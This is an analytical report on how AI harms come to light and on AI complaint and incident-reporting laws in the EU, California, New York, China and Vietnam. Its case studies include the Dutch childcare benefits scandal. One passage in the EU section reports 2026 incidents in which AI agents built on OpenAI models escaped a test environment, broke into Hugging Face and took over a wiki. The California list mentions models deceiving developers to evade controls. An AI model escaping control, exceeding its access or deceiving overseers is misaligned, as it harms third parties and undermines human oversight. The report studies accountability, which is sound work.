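The method requires that the two lists cover the same place and period, that the researcher matches cases correctly, and that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using it to estimate how many actions of AI agents are missing from incomplete logs. Incidents can now be matched on a large scale. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor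 into 9,001 distinct incidents, using shared web links, dates, similar wording and the judgement of language models. They told the models to keep doubtful pairs separate to avoid erasing an incident by mistake. This is sensible for a collection, but it would distort capture-recapture, because every missed match raises the estimate. If the researcher in the example recognised only 10 of the 12 shared cases, the estimated total would be 240.

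Dependence between the lists is harder to deal with, and it usually lowers the estimate. The big databases all find cases through the news, so they are likely to share the widely reported cases and will all miss the unreported ones. Suppose there are 300 harms, of which only 100 could ever get into a newspaper. If one database catches 60 of those 100 and another independently catches 40, about 24 will be on both. The formula then gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, which is the correct number of newsworthy harms but omits the other 200. A third list would let a statistician allow for some kinds of dependence, but not for harms that have no chance of appearing on any list.

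In a closed country, harms that the press does not report may well be the majority. Two databases that both rely on a censored press could overlap almost completely, which would wrongly suggest that hardly anything was missing. At least one list has to come from a source independent of the news, such as hospital admissions, a confidential survey of benefit claimants or collision reports like California's. In most closed countries the government holds such records or decides who may collect them.

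## Who uncovered the AI harms we know about

In countries with open civic space, victims, lawyers, campaign groups and researchers exposed many of the best-known AI harms before any regulator did. But well-known cases are a biased sample, because newspapers report what outsiders uncover, while a fault that an inspector finds and fixes within a week may never become a story. Individual cases can show how people discovered a harm, what access they needed and how long officials took to act, but they are a poor guide to how often each kind of person makes the discovery. The best evidence on that comes from research on corporate fraud and newspaper closures, which did not study AI.

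### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority has paid part of parents' childcare costs. In 2013 the authority introduced a risk classification model, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines as an algorithmic system for scoring applications by their risk of inaccuracy. The model treated applicants' nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Between 2005 and 2019 the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and told them to repay their benefits in full, often tens of thousands of euros.

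Much of the damage came from rules rather than software. *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), the 2020 report of an inquiry by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer), describes three of them. Under an "all or nothing" approach, a family could lose its entitlement for a long period because of an irregularity. Officials refused payment by instalments to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. They also investigated parents in groups and accepted the risk of harming honest ones. The model scored applications, but these rules determined the consequences for families under suspicion, so only part of the scandal is an AI harm.

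Some of the earliest warnings about these rules came from inside the government. In August 2013 civil servants at the social affairs ministry pointed out that full repayment severely punished parents who had not knowingly done anything wrong. Their minister began receiving letters about the problem that December. In September 2014 the benefits office nevertheless stopped payments to about 232 families who used the same childminding agency, in an investigation called CAF 11. By February 2015 the office had concluded that it had no fraud case against the agency, but the families waited almost five more years for a decision to compensate them.

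Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, did much to bring the affair to light. According to Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, she fought the tax authority all the way to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which ruled in March 2017 that the authority had stopped payments unlawfully. In August the National Ombudsman, who investigates how public bodies treat citizens, published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of the 232 families. The finance ministry replied in November, just within the Ombudsman's three-month deadline (Ministerie van Financiën, 2017). According to the parliamentary inquiry, officials regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case whose problems they had already solved.

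Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that the Ombudsman later had to repeat the recommendation after another Council of State ruling about one of the families. The benefits office had demanded the family's 2014 benefit back because the family had not paid all its childcare costs for that year. The court found that the family could not pay for the last four months because the office had suddenly stopped the benefit.

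The affair became national news in September 2018. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing approach it had upheld for years, and in November an official advisory committee concluded that the tax authority's methods in CAF 11 had been institutionally biased. The public also learned in 2019 that the authority had used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles, according to Heikkila, who covered the scandal for Politico. By then the model was about six years old. The families had complained about stopped payments, which they could see, and the software behind the fraud checks became public only after the payments had become a scandal.

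In March 2020 the advisory committee and the government's own audit service reported that the problems went well beyond CAF 11, something the complainants had not been able to establish. The data protection authority separately investigated how the benefits office had used nationality to select people for checks. These investigations were real patrols, and they probably did more than any single complaint to show how many families the office had harmed. But they came years after the first warnings, and the auditors knew where to look because of the scandal.

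Dutch outsiders had every formal right that alarm oversight needs, including appeals, parliamentary questions and requests for government records, but these rights were often ineffective. The inquiry found that ministers repeatedly gave parliament late, incomplete or incorrect information. Officials answered some records requests partially, late or not at all, and in several cases they let the legal or political result they wanted influence what they released. They also interpreted an exemption for civil servants' personal policy opinions too broadly.

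### Other discoveries, and the access behind them

Denmark's welfare agencies use up to 60 models to flag people for fraud investigations. According to Amnesty International's announcement of its 2024 report, its researchers obtained partial access to four of them. One of the four, Model Abroad, is meant to find people who still receive benefits after moving abroad without telling the authorities. The model uses citizenship, and Amnesty objects that it prioritizes investigating people with "medium and high-strength ties" to countries outside the European Economic Area. Fortune (2024) reports Amnesty's finding that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of this model turned out not to be fraud.

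That percentage shows how many innocent people the agency investigates, but it doesn't prove that the model is inaccurate. If one recipient in a hundred had secretly moved abroad, random checks would be wrong 99 times in 100, and a model that was wrong 90 times in 100 would find fraud ten times as often. To show discrimination, a researcher would want to compare how often the model wrongly flags people of different nationalities, which requires data that the agency holds.

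Agencies elsewhere also restrict such data. In Britain, the campaign group Big Brother Watch complains that the welfare department either withholds its data protection impact assessments or publishes them with heavy redactions, according to Computer Weekly. These documents would show outsiders what personal data the department's models use. Campaigners have continued their work despite such restrictions. In France, Amnesty International called on the social security agency to stop using an algorithm it considers discriminatory (*France*, 2024).

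Outsiders can uncover some harms with less cooperation from the deployer. Richards and colleagues describe an investigation by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that TikTok's recommendations led new users to false or misleading content about the war in Ukraine within an hour of signing up. Anyone can repeat such a test by opening a TikTok account, but only a welfare agency can run invented claimants through its fraud model. In a hospital, public-sector researchers found that a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors than its developer had advertised. The developer answered that customers could adjust the model. Finding such errors requires comparing predictions with outcomes for many patients.

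At a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, students circulated AI-generated nude images of more than 30 girls in the summer of 2023. Some students and staff said they had seen the images in private group chats. The school learned of the images in October, and a parent wrote to other parents to demand a stronger response. Police investigated but recovered no images. The victims and their classmates had to speak up for this harm to be uncovered, because no records request or technical test would have revealed it.

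The table compares these cases with the use of facial recognition by police in Detroit.

| Harm | Who established it | Access they used | Official action | Earlier official check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch families in CAF 11 | Parents, their lawyer, the Ombudsman | Court appeals, official investigation | Decision to compensate after about five years | Courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019 |
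| Dutch families outside CAF 11 | Advisory committee and state audit service | Internal government records | Decision to compensate in 2020, years after the first demands | Same courts |
| Danish fraud models | Amnesty International | Partial access to four models | None reported by November 2024 | None known |
| Wrongful arrests in Detroit | People whom police had arrested | A lawsuit | New police rules after three false arrests | None known |
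| Errors of a sepsis model | Public-sector researchers | Results from hospital use | None known | None known |
| War misinformation on TikTok | NewsGuard | New user accounts | None known | None known |
| Fake nude images in Westfield | Students, then parents | Images in group chats | Police inquiry within months, state promise of new laws | None known |

The company or agency that ran the system did not announce the fault before others noticed it in any of these cases. One explanation, given in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), is that without legal reporting duties, developers and deployers have little reason to admit to harms that could lose them money or damage their reputation. But companies that quietly find and fix their own faults would not appear in such a table. Measuring how often insiders,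 journalists and inspectors make the discovery would require a large set of cases chosen by a fixed rule.

### Who detects corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, assembled such a set for large American companies. They began with every federal securities class action filed between 1996 and 2004, reasoning that law firms sue almost automatically when bad news lowers a share price. They then removed small companies, dismissed suits and settlements under $3 million, leaving 216 cases of alleged fraud. (Companies nearly always settled without admitting guilt.) For each case, they read about 800 news articles to identify who started the exposure. They sometimes credit someone other than the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal,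 not the employee Sherron Watkins.

Outsiders, meaning anyone not in the company's management or on its board, exposed 152 of the frauds. Employees, whom the study counts as outsiders, accounted for 17 per cent, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) for 14.5 per cent, the media and industry regulators for 13 per cent each, and auditors for 10.5 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices securities fraud, found only 7 per cent. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 per cent. Journalists seem to concentrate on the biggest scandals, much as the news in California covered fatal self-driving crashes better than minor collisions.

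Employees were good at uncovering fraud because they came across the evidence at work, while investors and regulators had to look for it. But 82 per cent of the employees who gave their names said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards helped to offset this risk. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the American government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money the government recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

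Auditors and the SEC also detected a larger share of frauds after the Enron scandal and the reforms of 2002, which demanded more of them. Auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent and the SEC's from 5 to 10 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) calculated that people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35 per cent of cases before the reforms and slightly more than half afterwards. The researchers found no sign, however, that new legal protection for whistleblowers led more employees to come forward.

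These are shares of detected frauds, and most frauds may go undetected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the undetected share using the fall of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large listed companies had been Andersen clients. After Enron, they all had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them with suspicion. The paper counts only frauds that began before this scrutiny, so the scrutiny could not have deterred them.

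Suppose that Andersen's clients and other companies were equally likely to be committing fraud, with probability *p*. Let *d* be the chance of exposure in normal times and *D* the chance under the extra scrutiny. The share of companies with an exposed fraud is then *pd* among the others and *pD* among Andersen's former clients, and dividing one by the other removes the unknown *p*:

*pd* / *pD* = *d* / *D* ≥ *d*

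The inequality holds because *D* cannot exceed 1. If 2 per cent of ordinary companies and 6 per cent of former Andersen clients had an exposed fraud, the detection probability in normal times would be at most one third. The best estimate is close to that, at 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. Different measures of misconduct gave ratios from 0.29 to 0.52. The method fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, but Dyck and colleagues cite several studies that found no such difference before 2001.

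A researcher could do the same for AI. If a scandal led every agency that had bought one supplier's welfare software to examine it, the researcher could compare the faults they found with those known at agencies using other suppliers. This would give an upper limit on the share of faults that normally come to light, even without a complete list of faults. The comparison would work only if the agencies published what they found and the suppliers' products had been about equally faulty.

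### What happens when a newspaper closes

Dyck and colleagues could not observe frauds that fear of exposure had prevented. In *When the local newspaper leaves town* (2021), Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter looked for that deterrent effect. They collected 26,450 violations of federal law between 2000 and 2017 at 10,647 factories, shops, warehouses and other facilities of listed American companies. More than half concerned workplace safety, and the rest ranged from pollution to fraud. During this time, 33 daily newspapers closed in areas with 1,357 of the facilities.

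Heese and colleagues measured how violations at a facility changed from the three years before a local newspaper closed to the three years after, and subtracted the change over the same period at facilities where no newspaper had closed. They controlled for fixed differences between facilities and for trends within each state. They report that violations rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent after a closure. The increase was concentrated in places with few other local newspapers and at companies that the local press had covered heavily.

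Heese and colleagues analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of violations, so the 1.1 per cent rise is relative to one plus the count. Since the average facility had only 0.16 violations a year, the true rise in violations is probably 8 to 10 per cent. They infer from the larger figure for penalties, 15.2 per cent, that violations also became costlier, but the additional violations alone could explain the entire rise in penalties. On their logarithmic scales, going from no penalty to the median one of about $15,000 is a step roughly 14 times as large as going from no violations to one, and 15.2 is roughly 14 times 1.1.

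A declining local economy might both close a newspaper and lead a factory to break the law. To rule this out, Heese and colleagues used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took income from newspapers but gave factories no obvious reason to break the law. Closures linked to Craigslist also led to more violations. When the researchers assigned closures to random years instead of the real ones, the effect almost disappeared. Releases of toxic substances, which are not in themselves illegal, rose by about 18.3 per cent after closures.

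The study covers only violations that federal agencies detected and punished. These rose after newspapers closed, most likely because companies behaved worse and the agencies caught some of the additional offences. If newspapers had merely passed tips to the agencies, recorded violations should have fallen. Workplace safety inspections did not change significantly after a closure, so the increase does not seem to have come from inspectors looking harder.

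AI harms often have no comparable record independent of the press. Suppose 100 harms occur in a region each year and newspapers report 30 of them. After most of the newspapers close, companies become careless and cause 110 harms a year, of which the remaining newspapers report 11. An incident database built from the news would show harms falling by almost two thirds, although they had risen by a tenth. Researchers could catch this error for self-driving cars by checking the California collision reports, but no such reports exist for a welfare ministry's algorithm.

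### What carries over to AI

Insiders are probably important in uncovering AI harms, as they are in uncovering corporate fraud. Employees of a developer or a welfare agency see error rates, complaints and internal warnings that outsiders cannot. In the Netherlands, civil servants raised the problem of harsh repayment in 2013. Fear of losing their jobs would deter insiders from speaking out, as it does in corporate fraud cases. Whistleblower rewards are harder to apply, because a government may pay a share of the money it recovers from a fraudulent contractor, but it recovers nothing when its own ministry has wrongly taken money from parents.

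Investors are also much less useful for detecting AI harms, because no share price falls when a ministry wrongly refuses benefits. Dyck and colleagues attribute up to 38 per cent of corporate fraud detections to people who follow a company's finances, including analysts, auditors and short sellers. If these people were absent and nobody replaced them, employees and the media would account for nearly half of the remaining detections (30 of 62 percentage points). This rough calculation suggests that detecting harms from governments' use of AI depends more on free speech and a free press than detecting corporate fraud does.

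The newspaper study is harder to apply to closed countries. An American town that loses its daily paper still has national newspapers, courts and 44 federal agencies that punish violations. A government that censors all newspapers would presumably remove more deterrence than one closure does. But newspapers in the study could deter companies partly because regulators were ready to impose penalties. Press reports about a ministry may have less effect where no one can penalise it. Heese and colleagues also cite research showing that local newspapers write too favourably about local companies that advertise in them.

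### Alarms that officials ignored

The Dutch case can also serve as evidence against alarm oversight. The country had a free press, independent courts and an ombudsman, yet families waited more than five years. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that some delay is inherent in the method. Officials answer for a system only after its effects become visible, long after its designers decided what it optimises and which trade-offs it makes. On this view, even where people can speak freely, their complaints come too late to prevent the harm, and an overseer should set limits before anyone uses the system.

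Reporting a harm also does not guarantee a response. Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged news reports that contain a response from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found tagged responses for only 48. Of the 163 tagged reports, five were official statements that the responsible organisation had made on its own initiative. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had published racist messages on Twitter within a day of its launch. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims or legislators, or comments that journalists had requested.

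Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely either. In 45 per cent of all incidents, one organisation had both developed and deployed the system, but these made up only 33 per cent of those with responses. Incidents in which both developer and deployer were unknown, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4 per cent of all incidents but 29 per cent of those with responses. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded new laws because they had nobody to hold accountable. After the Westfield case, for example, New Jersey committed to drafting a law against AI-generated nude images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill.

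Governments gave some of the poorest responses. Richards and colleagues found only one response to incidents in which a public body had used another organisation's system, and it covered two incidents in Detroit. The Detroit police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but continued to defend the technology. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies respond more fully to organisations than to individual users. Microsoft opened an inquiry within a month when its AI harmed an organisation, but offered Tay's users only the blog post.

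A missing tag is weak evidence that nobody acted, because the tagging is recent, a small team does it, and it was designed to record statements by developers and deployers, not rulings by courts or regulators. Still, the poor record of public bodies is consistent with the view that alarms fail mainly when the overseer would rather not know. If that view is right, the weakness also exists in open countries, and closed civic space makes it worse.

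Defenders of alarm oversight can reply that late detection still led to repair. The Dutch government decided to compensate parents, the highest administrative court changed its case law, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. But repair has been slow. The Netherlands still had a state secretary for benefits redress in 2026, and one mother told Heikkila that the affair had taken nine years of her life. In Denmark, Amnesty was still asking for a ban on nationality data when it published its findings.

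The chance to try again helped the Dutch parents more than speed did. Ministers did not act on the letters of 2013 and 2014 or on the Ombudsman's first report, but the parents and their supporters could still go back to court, to newspapers and to members of parliament. If each attempt has a one-in-six chance of making a government act, the chance that at least one of six independent attempts succeeds is about two in three. The Dutch attempts were not independent. The Ombudsman's report gave journalists and members of parliament an official finding to cite, so even a warning that ministers ignored could make the next one harder to dismiss.

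## Who may complain and who must report under AI law

The Dutch parents appealed against tax decisions, wrote to an ombudsman and requested government records, using rights that had nothing to do with AI. Several governments have since passed laws that let people complain about AI systems or require companies to report incidents. The European Union has gone furthest, though in 2026 it postponed much of what a welfare claimant would need. Laws in California and New York cover only the developers of the most powerful models. China and Vietnam, both rated closed by the CIVICUS Monitor in 2025, have their own rules, so complaint channels can exist in law even where civic space is closed.

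### Complaints and explanations in the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Article 85 allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of national body that also checks the safety of toys and machines. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a campaign group can complain about a system that has never affected its members.

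Article 85 of the AI Act requires the authority to take complaints into account and handle them by its own procedures, but it sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right to a decision. This reading is based on *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

A complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, and a wrong decision does not necessarily breach it. The rules on accuracy, data quality and human oversight apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been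 published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields affected. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Until then, a wrongly refused claimant has few provisions to cite. She could complain about a breach of the Act's bans or transparency rules, but hardly about an inaccurate model. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have also covered AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. Parents in a European case like Westfield could now complain about the app as well as go to the police.

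Older systems have even longer to comply. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use at the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, but the amendments set no final date for private companies. A ministry that bought its fraud model in 2025 and never altered it could wait until 2030, and a lender with an equally old, unaltered credit model could wait indefinitely.

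Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help a victim trace the harm to software. But people who don't suspect that software was involved will not ask, and the deployer's duty to tell them has been postponed. Article 86 has not been postponed, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which has, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

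The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, oversees a few systems in place of national authorities. They include most chatbots whose developer also built the underlying model, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform. The Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints about these systems from anyone, but complainants must give their names and contact details. The AI Office promises confidentiality and tells people if their complaint is outside its remit. The AI Office must reply within four months when a national authority asks it to act, but it has no such deadline for complaints from individuals.

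The form also excludes complaints that the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has broken the duties that apply only to such models. Only companies that build products on someone else's model can make those complaints, through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. A panel of scientific experts can also alert the AI Office to risks from a model. A journalist or user with the same evidence has no formal channel but can still publish it.

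### Insiders and equality bodies

Employees who report breaches get better terms. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to the developer of a general-purpose model, or of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. They can anonymously send documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the deadlines: acknowledgement within seven working days, a decision within fourteen on whether the AI Office is competent, and feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act.

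This makes sense because research on corporate fraud found that employees made a large share of discoveries and usually suffered for it. But the tool would not have helped the Dutch civil servants who warned about repayments in 2013. The AI Office does not supervise ordinary benefits models, so users of such a model would have to go to a national channel, and the civil servants were warning about a harsh rule rather than a breach of AI law.

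Article 77 also lets equality bodies, data protection authorities and other bodies that enforce fundamental rights demand documents about an AI system. If the documents do not settle whether somebody's rights have been infringed, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of a high-risk system. They can act on a complaint or on their own initiative.

The 2026 amendments removed wording that had limited this power to the listed high-risk uses, but they also made the market surveillance authority an intermediary, which must now obtain the documents from the developer or deployer and pass them on without undue delay. If the market surveillance authority is slow or unwilling, the rights body loses time, though it keeps any power it has under other laws to demand documents directly. The rights body must keep what it receives confidential. Where a police or immigration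 authority has developed its own high-risk system, the technical documentation stays on that authority's premises, and only officials with security clearance may see it.

### What developers must tell European authorities

Article 73 requires the developer of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occurred. Sidhu and colleagues list what counts as a serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Near misses do not count. The developer must report once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption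 of critical infrastructure.

A benefits model that discriminated by nationality could meet the definition, because it could breach fundamental rights obligations. A model that was merely inaccurate probably would not, even if it refused 20,000 people. The developer may not know about either problem, since refused claimants write to the ministry, not its software supplier. The Act therefore also requires deployers to report serious incidents to the developer and the authorities, but that duty is also postponed. Like Article 86, Article 73 took effect in August 2026 but covers a category of systems to which the law does not yet apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still gave August 2026 as the starting date.

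Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, already in force, to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents to the AI Office (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

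Several incidents that year showed how much this duty depends on other people noticing problems. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its own models were responsible. The models had escaped from a test environment, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the case reportable but warn that future ones may not be. The duty may leave a gap because it begins only when a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked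 German wiki*.

The hijacked wiki was a German website that thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly took over in May. OpenAI had reported it to the Commission by September, when The Brussels Times published *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But The Next Web notes that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the takeover. In a third case, known as RubyGems, OpenAI filed no formal report, as the Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, so the missing report does not prove a violation.

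According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. Evidently the reports it had received did not give it a complete list. The public has even less information because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, reports go to different parts of the EU system and no one has a mandate to combine or publish them.

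### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, and requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident:

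- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

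Only the last can count before anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so under this definition it may well not have been reportable in California. Arnold and Llerena take the incident as evidence that the United States needs better rules on sharing information.

SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public. It protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. The law keeps individual reports out of public records, but from 2027 the Office must produce an anonymized annual summary.

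New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 2027. An earlier version would have tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage, but the final one adopts California's definition. Neither state's law would help a resident whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a benefit. That person would have to use the ordinary appeals, as the Dutch parents had to.

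### China and Vietnam

China regulated chatbots earlier, through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The Measures require companies that offer such services to the public to set up a convenient way to complain, publish their procedures and time limits for handling complaints, and tell complainants the result. Users may also complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the law. On paper, the Measures entitle complainants to more of a reply than Article 85 does in the EU, but they contain no specific protection against retaliation.

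Companies must also report illegal content to the authorities when they discover it. Chinese law defines such content broadly enough to include calls to subvert state power, so the duty serves censorship at least as much as safety. A company would have to report its chatbot's forbidden political statements, but the duty would not cover a benefits model that rejects honest applicants, because that model produces no illegal content. The Measures do not cover such a model either, since it generates no text or images for the public.

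Separate rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report more serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most other operators. They also encourage organisations and individuals to report incidents. These deadlines are much shorter than the EU's, but the rules mainly concern attacks, breakdowns and data leaks. They would probably cover AI agents that broke into another company's servers, as happened at Hugging Face, but probably not welfare software that runs without interruption and gives wrong answers.

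Vietnam comes closer to the European approach. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. When an AI system causes a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or withdraw it and notify the authorities. Deployers and users are also expected to record and report incidents, so the law relies partly on outsiders to raise an alarm. Their reports go to a government portal, and users may be afraid to report a ministry's own system.

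These rules conflict with a statement by Mengesha and colleagues that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction other than the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, had already counted China alongside the EU because of the 2023 Measures. Part of the disagreement is over what "incident" means. If it means harm to people, a duty to report illegal content doesn't count, and China can reasonably be left off the list of mandates. But Chinese users have an explicit right to make reports, so it is harder to maintain that China doesn't encourage voluntary ones. Vietnam, whose law had been in force for two months by May 2026, is the clearest exception to the statement.

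The table compares the rules and treats legal duties to report as a form of patrol, because the overseer demands the data in advance. These duties are an unusually weak form of patrol, because the company decides whether it has noticed anything it must report.

| Rule | Who starts the process | Who receives the report | Is the result public? | Alarm or patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU complaint | Anyone | National authority or AI Office | AI Office publishes its final decisions on breaches | Alarm |
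| EU explanation | Person affected | Deployer | No | Neither, but it can supply evidence for an alarm |
| EU whistleblower tool | Insiders | AI Office | No | Alarm |
| EU rights bodies' requests | Equality bodies and similar | National authority | No | Patrol, often after an alarm |
| EU incident reports | Developers | National authority or AI Office | No | Patrol |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, or the public | Office of Emergency Services | Annual summary from 2027 | Both |
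| New York's RAISE, from 2027 | Frontier developers | State authorities | No duty to publish reports | Patrol |
| China, complaints about generative AI | Users | Company or authorities | No | Alarm |
| China, illegal content | Companies | Authorities | No | Patrol |
| China, cybersecurity incidents | Network operators, or the public | Authorities | No | Both |
| Vietnam, serious incidents | Developers, deployers and users | Authorities | No | Both |

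### One refusal in the EU and in China

Suppose a woman in an EU country applies for housing benefit in March 2028, after the high-risk rules have taken effect. The agency refuses her because its new model wrongly classifies her irregular earnings as concealed income. A man in a Chinese county applies for the minimum living allowance, a payment to the poorest households, and similar software makes the same error. Each could take the following steps.

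| Step | In the EU | Outside help needed | In China | Outside help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learn that software was involved | Agency must say so | None | Agency must say how it uses his data, with exceptions | An insider or newspaper, if it stays silent |
| 2. Get an explanation | Request under the AI Act | None | Request under the data protection law | None |
| 3. Recover the payment | Appeal to the agency, then a court | Often a lawyer for the court | Appeal to the local government, then a court | Often a lawyer for the court |
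| 4. Find others with the same problem | Compare refusals | Association or newspaper | Compare refusals | Association or newspaper |
| 5. Have the model examined | Complaint to the market surveillance authority or equality body | Usually an association | Complaint to the data protection authorities | Usually an association |
| 6. Respond if officials do nothing | Courts, parliament, press | Lawyer, association and newspaper | Higher officials, prosecutors | An official willing to act |

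The first three steps are similar in China. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them, and a right to refuse decisions made by a machine alone. State bodies must tell people how they process their data, unless this would impede their official duties. Officials could use that exception to keep a fraud model secret, though the EU also permits some restrictions on explanations. A Chinese applicant has 60 days to ask for a free administrative review, and can then sue. The law on suits against officials specifically mentions failure to pay the minimum living allowance.

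In either country, the applicant may get the money without help from a campaigner or a journalist, and the model may still refuse other people. An agency can correct one file and treat the mistake as a clerical error. Its explanation will cover only the decision about that applicant, not the thousands of other decisions that would reveal a pattern.

The two routes separate at the fourth step. In the EU, a tenants' association can ask its members for refusal letters, or a newspaper can ask its readers. The association can then complain to the market surveillance authority in its own name, with forty cases instead of one. The authority can demand the developer's documentation and training data, and the equality body can ask the authority to test the model. These are strong powers, but somebody has to give the authority a reason to use them against another part of the state. The authority may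 not be able to threaten a fine, because each EU country decides how far fines apply to public bodies.

The Chinese applicant can complain to the authorities responsible for data protection, which must tell him the outcome. If the complaint is justified, they or a higher body can order the agency to correct its conduct. But he has no independent way to show that his case is part of a pattern. Chinese law allows public-interest suits over data violations that harm many people, but only prosecutors, consumer organisations named in law and organisations chosen by the internet regulator can bring them, so an association founded by the refused applicants could not. He can also complain to petition offices and telephone hotlines, which officials sometimes use to spot patterns.

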